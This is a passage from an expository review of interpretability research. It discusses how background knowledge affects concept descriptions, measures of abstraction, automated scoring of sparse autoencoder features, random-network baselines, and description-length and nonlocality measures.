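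There is evidence of similar shifts in how people classify things. Most people recognize a bird as a bird more quickly than as an animal or a particular species. Reviewing earlier work, Hagen, Vuong and colleagues report in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* (2023) that birdwatchers, car enthusiasts and dog-show judges recognize objects in their own field at a more specific level.

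Background knowledge can also change within a single experiment. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) showed people a striped and spotted "magic egg" that changed the length of any stick it touched. The rule was that the new length equals the old length times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. One group first saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three harder ones. Another group saw the harder ones first. By the end, both groups had the same six examples, but 37.8% of the first group stated the rule and only 6% of the second. The people who did well had mostly worked out the multiplication first and then reused it as a single piece. Like Feldman's experiments, this one measured how hard a rule is to find, not how long it takes to describe. But the rule's length in basic arithmetic was the same for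 both groups, so it can't explain the difference. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) similarly found that the time people took to build a pattern depended on how much searching remained once they had made reusable parts, not on the length of the shortest solution in basic shapes.

Two people can also build up background knowledge together. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49 pairs worked on block towers, with one person typing instructions and the other building. The instructions were about blocks at first ("two blocks placed horizontally side by side"), but by the fourth round people wrote things like "upside down U". References to individual blocks fell from 7.3 per trial to 3.6, while the accuracy of the towers rose from 0.88 to 0.98 out of 1. The vocabularies of different pairs also grew further apart. The same could easily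 happen to a team that labels features together for months, and an outsider would then find the labels short but not very helpful.

### Too specific or too general

When a listener can understand several descriptions of the same thing, someone has to choose between them. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, start with a network that recognizes coffee in photographs. For one photograph, "dark brown, with foam" seems like a good explanation, but if the network also accepts lighter coffee, "dark brown" is too specific and "brown" is better. A flower pattern in the foam is also too specific if the network accepts foam without one. "Rounded shapes" fits all the pictures but is too general.

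Their proposal is to make the explanation as general as possible without turning it into a list. They treat a concept as a set $S$ of cases and call it decomposable if it splits into two different parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, at no extra cost:

$$K(S) \overset{+}{=} K(S_1) + K(S_2 \mid p^*_{S_1})$$

Here $p^*_{S_1}$ is the shortest program for $S_1$, and the plus sign means "up to a constant". The best explanation of a case is then a largest set that contains the case, includes only things the classifier accepts, and is not decomposable. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red or yellow, and we call both colours "redow". Describing redow takes as much information as describing red and then yellow, so it is decomposable, and the explanation for a red object should just be "red". "Bright colour" covers many hues, but a single number for brightness picks them all out and splitting it up would require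 extra information, so it is not decomposable.

This matches most people's intuitions about the examples, but the result depends much on those intuitions. As before, the constant can outweigh a concept as small as red. And if a machine's language had redow as a basic term, redow would be shorter to describe than its two parts and would no longer be decomposable, which is the grue problem again. Lemeire and Buijsman accept that the measure depends on the choice of language, and one of their own examples shows why this matters. A pigeon that pecks when it sees red, sees food or feels a tickle seems to need three explanations. But if someone measured its brain and found the same process behind all three, "something stimulating" would be a good single explanation. A polysemantic neuron could also have a good single explanation of this kind.

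Even a concept of about the right breadth may not be much use. Krishnan and Martens tried seven chess tactics on 325,830 positions. Their rule for threats matched 96% of positions, which they considered too general, and their rule for discovered checks matched almost none. The fork rule matched 32%, which they thought was a reasonable balance. Yet the moves it suggested diverged more from the best moves of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, than random legal moves did (676 against 328).

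### Theory-laden and value-laden explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation of a network is relative to the interpreter. It is *theory-laden* because it depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and sense of what is easy to understand, and *value-laden* because it also depends on what the interpreter wants to do. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. They add that interpretation always happens at some level of precision, and that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

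The three descriptions of the fork illustrate the first claim, and the extra 42 words illustrate the second. It is harder to say how far this relativity extends. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think explanations can be faithful or unfaithful, and they define a faithful explanation as one whose intermediate steps closely match the model's activations. On this view, my background knowledge affects which faithful explanation I can use, but an explanation doesn't become faithful because I find it easy. This seems right, though we still have to choose a precision measure to decide what counts as "closely".

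They also reject the hope of understanding a model purely in its own terms, because every method, including sparse autoencoders, makes assumptions. Every method does make assumptions, but it doesn't follow that every method needs human concepts. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at once, which is a theory about the model. Researchers could keep that assumption and drop labels like "code error", which depend on a reader who knows what code is.

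### When the describer is a language model

Language models now write many of the descriptions, so the background knowledge behind a description is often a model's. The model's instructions also set a purpose for the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reprints a prompt instructing a model to describe the "semantic content" of a vector of activations in two or three snippets of text. A concept that takes a page to explain is unlikely to come through in that format, whoever reads the result.

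A language model's concepts are close to ours in some ways. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared more than 40 models with human judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models broadly agreed with people about which items belong together, but they were worse at capturing how typical an item is of its category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). So $K(c \mid B)$ could be small for a model and large for a person, or the reverse. If one model writes a label and another checks it, the label could work well for both models and still mislead a human reader.

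The describer's knowledge can also get into the description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of a model's activations often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. One remedy is to use a describer that resembles the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained for the task explained themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones, and that explanations of features improved as the two models became more similar. However, if the target has concepts people lack, the describer most like it may also be the least able to identify what a human reader is missing.

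### Writing the background down

In most of this work $B$ stays in somebody's head or in a model's weights. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, write it down as a graph that links specific concepts to general ones, such as *oak* to *tree*. They then place a model's outputs on the graph. If an image classifier gives 60% to oak and 20% each to two other trees, *tree* gets their sum, 100%. They reason that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar, so its confusions show how it groups them.

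They define three measures over a set $D$ of inputs. Write $v_{ik}$ for the total probability at concept $k$ on input $i$, and $H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v \log v$ for the entropy of a set of such values, which is high when the model is undecided. *Abstraction match* is the average amount of indecision that disappears on moving from a lower level of the graph to a higher one:

$$M = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i} \big[ H(V_i^{\text{lower}}) - H(V_i^{\text{higher}}) \big]$$

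*Concept co-confusion* measures how often the model hesitates between two particular concepts, $k$ and $l$:

$$C(k, l) = \frac{\sum_i H(\{v_{ik}, v_{il}\})}{\sum_i H(\{0.5, 0.5\})}$$

For one input, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. *Subgraph preference* is the share of inputs on which the highest value in one part of the graph beats the highest value in another:

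$$P(s_a, s_b) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[ \max_{k \in s_a} v_{ik} > \max_{k \in s_b} v_{ik} \big]$$

Boggust and colleagues first tested an image classifier with 67.7% accuracy. They used the 100 classes of a standard dataset and the 20 groups that the dataset's makers had put them in. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the model's uncertainty disappeared at the level of the group *people*. But most of its mistakes crossed group boundaries. Cases where the model settled on a single class or group made up nearly half of its decisions but only 18% of its mistakes.

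For language models, the researchers used WordNet, a large hierarchy of English words. An existing test checked whether a model ranked one specific answer ("Alberta") above one general answer ("Canada"). BERT-large, an older language model, ranked the specific one higher on 42% of questions about locations. When they compared all the more specific answers with all the more general ones, the figure rose to 97%. However, this comparison uses the highest value on each side, which gives an advantage to the side with more words.

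They also applied the method to hospital records, using a medical hierarchy with 21,116 entries as the graph and testing the codes that people had assigned. Medical coders noticed too many "unspecified" diagnoses. The World Health Organization had already made later versions of the hierarchy more specific, so some of the fault here lay with the hierarchy itself.

The image classifier also produced a grouping that makes sense but isn't in the graph. On one picture it divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin, roughly 60/20/20. The graph puts sharks under fish and the other two under aquatic mammals. If shark had the 60%, the entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 0.97 one level up, which gives a match score of 0.40. The same split among three kinds of tree would score 1.37. Adding a "large ocean animals" group to the graph would also raise the shark picture's score to 1.37, without any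 change to the model.

Boggust and colleagues recognize this and suggest a graph based on visual similarity for anyone who doesn't need the biology. But they could defend the grouping because they already knew what sharks, whales and dolphins have in common. If the model had grouped three things by a property nobody had noticed, the score would have been just as low, and the grouping would have looked like an ordinary mistake. The method also measures only how a model groups its possible answers, so it would miss a concept that the model uses to reach an answer it gives with high confidence.

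Co-confusion may still be useful for finding unfamiliar groupings, because it can list pairs that the model often confuses but that are separate in the graph. One such pair in the language models was *lawyer* and *painter*. The experts who saw it suspected a quirk of the training data and wanted to check. The score would be the same if the models had learned a real similarity.

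## Whether anyone can recognize the concept

Boggust and colleagues compared a model with a predefined list of concepts. An older method scores each unit of an image classifier on how well it matches something on such a list. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced it for convolutional units, which are pattern detectors that a network applies at every position in a picture. The list comes from Broden, a dataset that *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes as 60,000 pictures with maps showing where over a thousand concepts appear, including objects, materials, colours and textures.

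For a unit $k$ and a concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels in picture $x$ that show $c$, and $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) explains that the unit counts as a detector for $c$ if the score is above 0.04.

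That threshold is low. Suppose dogs cover 1,000 pixels, and a unit highlights 1,000 pixels of which 80 show dogs. The score is $80/1{,}920 \approx 0.042$, so the unit passes as a dog detector although 92% of what it highlights isn't dog. Most units still fail. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in the network that did best, only a small fraction of units passed as a detector for any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit. A longer version of the original paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that the ranking of networks stays stable when the threshold changes. That stability is enough for comparing networks, but it doesn't explain why a particular unit failed. Both versions of the paper acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a human concept that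 is missing from Broden.

### Judgments by people

People can judge a unit without a fixed list of concepts. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then showed them two new pictures and asked which one would strongly activate the unit. The unit's score was the percentage of people who chose correctly.

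People didn't have to name anything in this test. They could choose correctly just because the pictures seemed to belong together, so a concept without a word could still pass. Of the recognition tests in this section, this is probably the fairest to unfamiliar concepts.

Testing with human participants is also slow, and the experiments cost $12,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a program in place of the participants. The program chooses whichever new picture is most similar to one of the nine examples, using a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. It predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers (an accuracy measure of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) and less well for later ones. But one would expect to find abstract concepts, whose examples needn't look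 alike, in later layers, so the automated test is weakest where unfamiliar concepts seem most likely.

### One feature from examples to score

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate both the describing and the judging for language models. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for SAE features and illustrated it with a feature that seems to be about going back.

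They first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where the feature is active. They then collect 40 passages of 32 tokens each and mark the active tokens. For this feature, the passages include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the passages and writes a description. They instruct it to be concise and not to list several possible interpretations, which in effect limits $L_h$. It describes this feature as prepositions and verbs of "directional movement or change, often indicating a return".

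A second language model, the scorer, then gets the description and five new passages. In the illustration, it predicts that the feature is active on passages about going back, about the term "regression" and about game species being driven somewhere, and inactive on one that names a baritone and one about students entering. The auto-interpretability score measures how well such predictions match the real activations, and it has three common versions.

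In *detection*, the scorer judges whole passages. If it accepts 80 of 100 passages where the feature is active and rejects 70 of 100 where it isn't, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75$. Guessing gives 0.5. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. The arithmetic is the same. (Some researchers instead report the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, which is also 0.5 for guessing.)

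*Simulation* is OpenAI's original version. The scorer predicts a number $s_t$ for each token $t$, and the score is its correlation with the real activation $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Suppose the real activations on "were forced to retreat" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. Predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a correlation of 1. If the scorer also predicts 10 for "forced", the correlation falls to 0.58.

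Rare features may get no score. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers skip any feature that varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments.

For the largest dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B, descriptions had a median score of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. People also rated how well the descriptions fitted particular passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. So descriptions with higher scores also tend to look better to people.

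However, the three versions can give conflicting scores for the same feature. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. From this description, the scorer could tell which words to look for but not which passages. Another feature, active on parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts the feature was active on.

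A single feature's score also depends heavily on luck. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two language models repeatedly, changing one choice at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

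Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. A value near 1 means the scores are repeatable, and the researchers call anything under 0.5 poor. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, the value was about zero for simulation in both models, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. Averages over many features were much steadier.

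### Random networks score well too

The averages have a different problem, which is that they may not depend on the model having learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They compared the trained models with three kinds of randomized model. In the first, they replaced every parameter with random noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time it occurred.

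For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, at every layer of the smaller models and at every fourth layer of the largest. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each token (here $k = 32$) and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and make the predictions, and reported mainly fuzzing scores.

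| Version of the model | Auto-interpretability scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance | rises in later layers |
| Randomized (three kinds) | similar to trained, especially in larger models | mostly low, with no such rise |
| Control, with fresh noise for each token | near chance | high throughout |

The scores for trained and randomized models were far closer to each other than to the control. Several standard measures of reconstruction quality showed the same pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues consider fuzzing the least reliable version, but this probably doesn't undermine the result, since Heap and colleagues compared averages, kept the procedure fixed and found similar curves for detection.

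A randomized network can get a good score because it treats each word consistently. The word "return" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into vectors that are similar to one another, so an SAE can find a direction for "return". The describer is given 40 passages with "return" marked and writes "the word 'return'". This description is easy to test because the scorer only has to check for that word. In the control, the word has no consistent vector, so there is nothing for the SAE to find.

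Heap and colleagues offer the more general explanation that random layers may preserve structure already in the text. If an input is a mixture of a few sparse ingredients, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture of the same ingredients in new directions. Their toy experiments suggest that random layers may even make the structure sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the language models.

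They had expected the randomized models to yield simpler features, and measured this with token entropy. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the share of feature $i$'s total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token $t$ of the vocabulary. Then

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_{i,t} \log_2 p_{i,t}$$

A feature active only on "return" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on "return", "back", "retreat" and "regression" has 2 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend less on particular words. In randomized models, it stayed low.

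So token entropy shows a difference that the scores miss, but it isn't a measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control also had high entropy, because noise spreads over many words. A feature with low entropy could still be abstract. A neuron active on full stops has zero entropy, but OpenAI notes that it might be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences.

Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from randomized models, and they call for measures of a feature's "abstractness". (One such measure, feature nonlocality, uses no human words.) They argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

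An earlier result seems to point the other way. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a gap in their smallest models, and that it narrowed as the models grew. This is a good reply, because the trend appears in their own data.

The other result comes from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that language and board games differ. A concept like "serendipitous" is rare in text and has its own word, so a random network passes it on almost unchanged, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. Krishnan and Martens' fork rule, which matched 32% of positions, fits this explanation, but it remains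 a conjecture because none of these studies varied how rare the concepts were. If it is right, the scores are least informative for text, where researchers use them most.

Paulo and colleagues also tested a random dictionary on a trained model, without training the SAE, and the median detection score was only 0.54. A good score therefore requires the SAE to have found some regularity, though that regularity may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with one half frozen at random values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several other tests. When a classifier could use five features to detect a known concept, they were only 3–8% worse.

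### What a low score can mean

A feature might score 0.55 on detection, barely better than guessing, for several reasons. Researchers who discard low-scoring features treat the score as a fact about the feature itself.

The feature may be noise, like those in a random dictionary, or the examples drawn for it may have been unrepresentative by chance. Drawing a second set would help to distinguish these two cases.

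It may be a mixture. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. The researchers also found that neurons at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were harder to describe than those at the three other layers they tried, and many of the ones they inspected by hand looked polysemantic. The casino-and-healthcare pair also came from layer 12, though it consists of SAE features rather than neurons.

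The description may be bad even though the feature is simple. Paulo and colleagues had Llama describe one feature twice. Given a random sample of the feature's activations, Llama wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. Given the strongest activations, it wrote that the feature is about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. But the strongest activations don't always give the better description. For a feature about buffers, they scored 0.74 against 0.93 for the random sample, because Llama missed weaker uses such as the name Buffy.

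A describer who looks only at a feature's inputs can miss its effect on the output. One feature had a detection score of 0.6 and no simple pattern in its inputs, but when Paulo and colleagues increased its activity, the model wrote words related to reputation. They also found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how well a short phrase, the kind of description people use, predicted a feature's effect on the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 70.7% of the features they could describe reliably from both inputs and outputs had different meanings in the two.

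The describer may also be too weak or lack the background knowledge needed. Finally, the feature may stand for an unfamiliar concept that has no short description in words people already know. The score is low in all of these cases, so a researcher can't tell from it which one applies.

A high score doesn't rule out an unfamiliar concept either. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a feature responds to the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but the describer had labelled it "belt". The label scored highly on two of their four measures, including *purity*, which checks whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on text that fits the description. It failed on *clarity*, which checks whether new text that a language model writes from the description activates the feature. The label "violated expectation", from Pierucci and colleagues' imagined case, could also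 score well on purity, even if the model were drawing a finer distinction.

Two studies disagree about how dictionary size affects labels, possibly because they tested the labels differently. Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher scores with a larger dictionary (0.76 against 0.73 on fuzzing). Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features, and they suspect that the finer concepts are harder to put into words. Paulo and colleagues used random inactive passages, which were rarely close to the concept. A rough label is enough to reject a random passage, but not to write one that activates a very specific feature.

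Templeton and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text where the feature was active. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others with simple meanings, the description fitted very well where the feature was strongly active. It was harder to check whether a feature is active on all the text that fits its description. They write that many features may represent something more specific than their examples show, and that this problem is worse for abstract features.

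### Whether better describers raise the scores

If features score badly because the describer is weak, a stronger describer should raise their scores. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, that scores rose with the describer's capabilities, and that GPT-4 still did worse than people.

In later comparisons, stronger models also wrote better descriptions, but the gains were smaller among the strongest models. In Puri and colleagues' tests on SAE features, average clarity rose from 0.39 with the smallest Llama model to 0.54 with a 70-billion-parameter one and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Purity rose from 0.35 to 0.70 and then 0.73 with the same models. Paulo and colleagues found median fuzzing scores of 0.70 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.76 for the 70-billion one and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human describers, who covered 100 features, also scored 0.75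 on fuzzing but did better than Claude on simulation (0.36 against 0.30).

I don't think we can conclude that describers have reached a ceiling and that the features cause the remaining low scores. These describers are old by now. They also saw one fixed set of examples and had one attempt, which is not how a person would investigate a puzzling feature.

Newer systems, including *SAGE* (2025), use AI agents to investigate and explain features. Liu and colleagues built another, DAFI, which gathers evidence and revises its descriptions when they fail a test. DAFI's descriptions of what activates a feature scored 13.1 percentage points higher than SAGE's. Liu and colleagues then had the agent extract general lessons from its successful revisions. With these lessons, its descriptions jointly passed the tests in 92% of new cases, up from 58%.

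The features hadn't changed, so about four fifths of the failures ($34/42$) came from how the agent worked. This is the best evidence so far that researchers have wrongly called some features uninterpretable. It doesn't show how common this mistake is among features in general, and an agent that revises its descriptions in response to a test may partly be learning to satisfy the test.

A concept may still be unfamiliar even if its score improves. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores ignore the length of a description, although they think shorter ones are more useful. If an agent needs a paragraph of qualifications to predict a feature, the feature may pass, but people may still have no such concept. Its $L_h$ would be finite but large, like that of a knight fork for someone who has never seen a chessboard. To find such features, researchers would need to report each description's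 length alongside its score.

### Concepts as sets that people can describe

The scores don't define what it means for a feature to have learned a concept. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) propose a definition based on sets in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A human concept is a set of data points, such as all examples of food. A feature, which they call a neuron, corresponds to the set of points where it is active. The feature has learned the human concept only if the two sets align. If the points that activate a feature are too varied to share a coherent abstraction, they call the feature "polysemantic or uninterpretable".

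They distinguish three levels of alignment. The weakest requires only that $\theta$ covers all of $C$, which a feature that is always active would do. The next requires $\theta$ to leave out everything else as well. Its error is

$$e(C, \theta) = \mu(\theta \setminus C) + \mu(C \setminus \theta)$$

where $\mu$ measures the share of the observed data in a set. If food makes up 10% of the data and a feature is active on 12%, with 9% in common, the feature wrongly includes 3% and misses 1%, so the error is 4%. The strongest level asks for a close fit beyond the observed data too.

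In a standard SAE, a feature switches on at a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can separate $C$ perfectly only if the convex hull of $C$ (the smallest region without dents that contains it) doesn't meet the convex hull of everything else. Several features that are active together enclose a region with several flat sides, so they can separate $C$ as long as no other cases fall inside its hull. In one experiment with artificial two-dimensional data, the best single feature scored 0.41 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a group of four scored 0.85. A feature that looks like a mixture by itself could therefore be one side of the region for a well-defined concept, and a procedure that describes features one at a time would miss that concept.

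Zhang and colleagues discuss discovering concepts that users don't know, and argue that this requires the strongest level of alignment. But their human concepts form a finite list, and they assume that every data point belongs to at least one concept on it. A feature could perfectly match a coherent but unfamiliar set of data points and still align with nothing on the list. It would then count as uninterpretable, along with features that respond to nothing in particular.

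Puri and colleagues are more permissive and say they don't want to enforce human boundaries between concepts. They let a feature cover several unrelated topics as long as its description mentions them all, but someone still has to be able to write that description.

The set account seems right as a definition of learning a *human* concept. The theorems don't require anyone to understand $C$, so one could add unfamiliar sets to the list. But every feature aligns perfectly with the set of inputs that activate it. If any set could count as a concept, a feature that responded to 5,000 randomly chosen pictures would have learned one. Requiring that people can describe the set rules this out, but it also rules out unfamiliar concepts. To include them, researchers would need another way to tell a coherent set from an arbitrary one.

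## Measures of abstraction that do not use human words

A coherent set of cases, whether or not anyone can describe it, might leave a trace inside the model that an arbitrary set doesn't. Attempts to measure such a trace are fairly new. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) noted that there was not yet a general information-based measure of abstraction in neural networks. Since then, researchers have mainly tried to count the bits needed to transmit a model's activations, or to measure how much of a text a feature depends on.

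### Counting the bits in a feature code

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone who must rebuild them to within a fixed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which features are active and how strongly. Among dictionaries with the same error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. This is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), and an SAE chosen this way is an MDL-SAE. The idea resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but uses the SAE's decoder in place of a universal machine, which makes the length easy to calculate.

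A rough upper limit on the length for one token is

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits that give one feature's strength, and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. One SAE for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on a token. Naming a feature takes $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.6$ bits, and its strength takes 7. The total is $65 \times 21.6$, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. (This comparison flatters the SAE, which captures only 93% of the variance.)

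A code can also be too sparse. A dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this code needs 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives about 2,006, since identifying one of $50{,}257^{128}$ passages takes 1,999 bits and recording the feature's strength takes 7. Either figure is higher than the ordinary SAE's.

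They tested the principle on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with SAEs that all had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits, as if they had memorized the examples. The dictionary that gave the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features were pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging because nothing in the calculation refers to strokes, but it counts as a success partly because people find strokes meaningful.

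Code length can also determine whether a combined concept should have its own feature. Suppose 10% of passages are in French and 10% are about law, independently of each other. If $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$, then two features need $H(0.1) + H(0.1) = 0.94$ bits per passage. An SAE could instead have one feature for French law, one for other French and one for other law. This is sparser, with 0.19 features active on average instead of 0.20, but it needs slightly more bits (0.95). If 8% of passages were both French and legal, the three features would need only 0.69 bits, so the combined concept should have its own feature.

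This calculation depends only on how often the two things occur together in the data, not on whether anyone has a word for French law. It also gives a reason to reject a feature for 5,000 pictures chosen by lottery. The pictures presumably have nothing in common in the activations, so the feature would add bits without reducing the error.

Code length favours general concepts in another way. An SAE that minimizes the number of active features will tend to learn "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. A code can instead record whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it's a bird. If animals appear in 20% of cases and birds in 5%, this takes an average of 0.88 bits per case, compared with 0.90 for coding the two features separately. The difference is small, but Ayonrinde and colleagues find that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

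However, description length ranks whole dictionaries and doesn't measure how abstract a single feature is. A short code also doesn't prove that the model learned the concepts in it. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs also reconstruct the activations of randomized networks fairly well, so those networks probably have short codes too.

### Why the features must make sense separately

The shortest code might be useless to a human reader, because a decoder could save bits by letting features change one another's meaning. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. If $z_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ and $e$ is the explanation, then

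$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

For example, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" separately can understand "big blue ball". The argument for this requirement is that nobody could remember how each pair of features interacts, since a dictionary of 25,000 features contains over 312 million pairs.

This brings back a human standard, but a weaker one than recognizability. A feature can meet it without resembling anything people know, as long as people can study the feature in isolation. Concepts that make sense only in combination would still fail, even if the model handled them easily. Ayonrinde and colleagues also say in a footnote that a feature is strictly an explanation only once it has an interpretation in natural language.

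Treating single directions as the units can also break up a concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together. Specifying which 2 of 100 blocks are active takes about 12 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary SAE would have to specify 6 of 300 directions, which takes about 40 bits. The full description length also includes the bits for the values inside each block, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest.

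Fel and colleagues then applied blocks to InceptionV1, an older image network with well-known curve-detecting neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each ordinary SAE feature, but a single block covered every orientation. Anyone who labelled the neurons one at a time would have found many specific curve detectors and missed the general concept. Human choices still affected the comparison, because Fel and colleagues set the permitted error by what certain tasks could tolerate. Classifying images needed about 80% of the variance and estimating depth about 90%, so a distinction that matters for neither task could be lost within the permitted error.

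### Feature nonlocality

A second approach does score individual features. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) is based on the idea that a feature for a particular word depends on that word alone, while a feature for something more abstract depends on evidence from throughout the passage.

Suppose feature $a$ is active on the token at position $T$, with activity $z_a(T)$. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of an earlier token $t$, or of the active token itself. The first step is to calculate how sensitive the feature is to each of these tokens:

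$$J_a(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2^2$$

This is large if a slight change to the token's embedding would change the feature's activity a lot. The second step turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, and the third takes the entropy of the shares:

$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t) \log_2 p_a(t)$$

Finally, Lin and colleagues average $H_a$ over the 32 cases where the feature is most active. The result is the feature's nonlocality.

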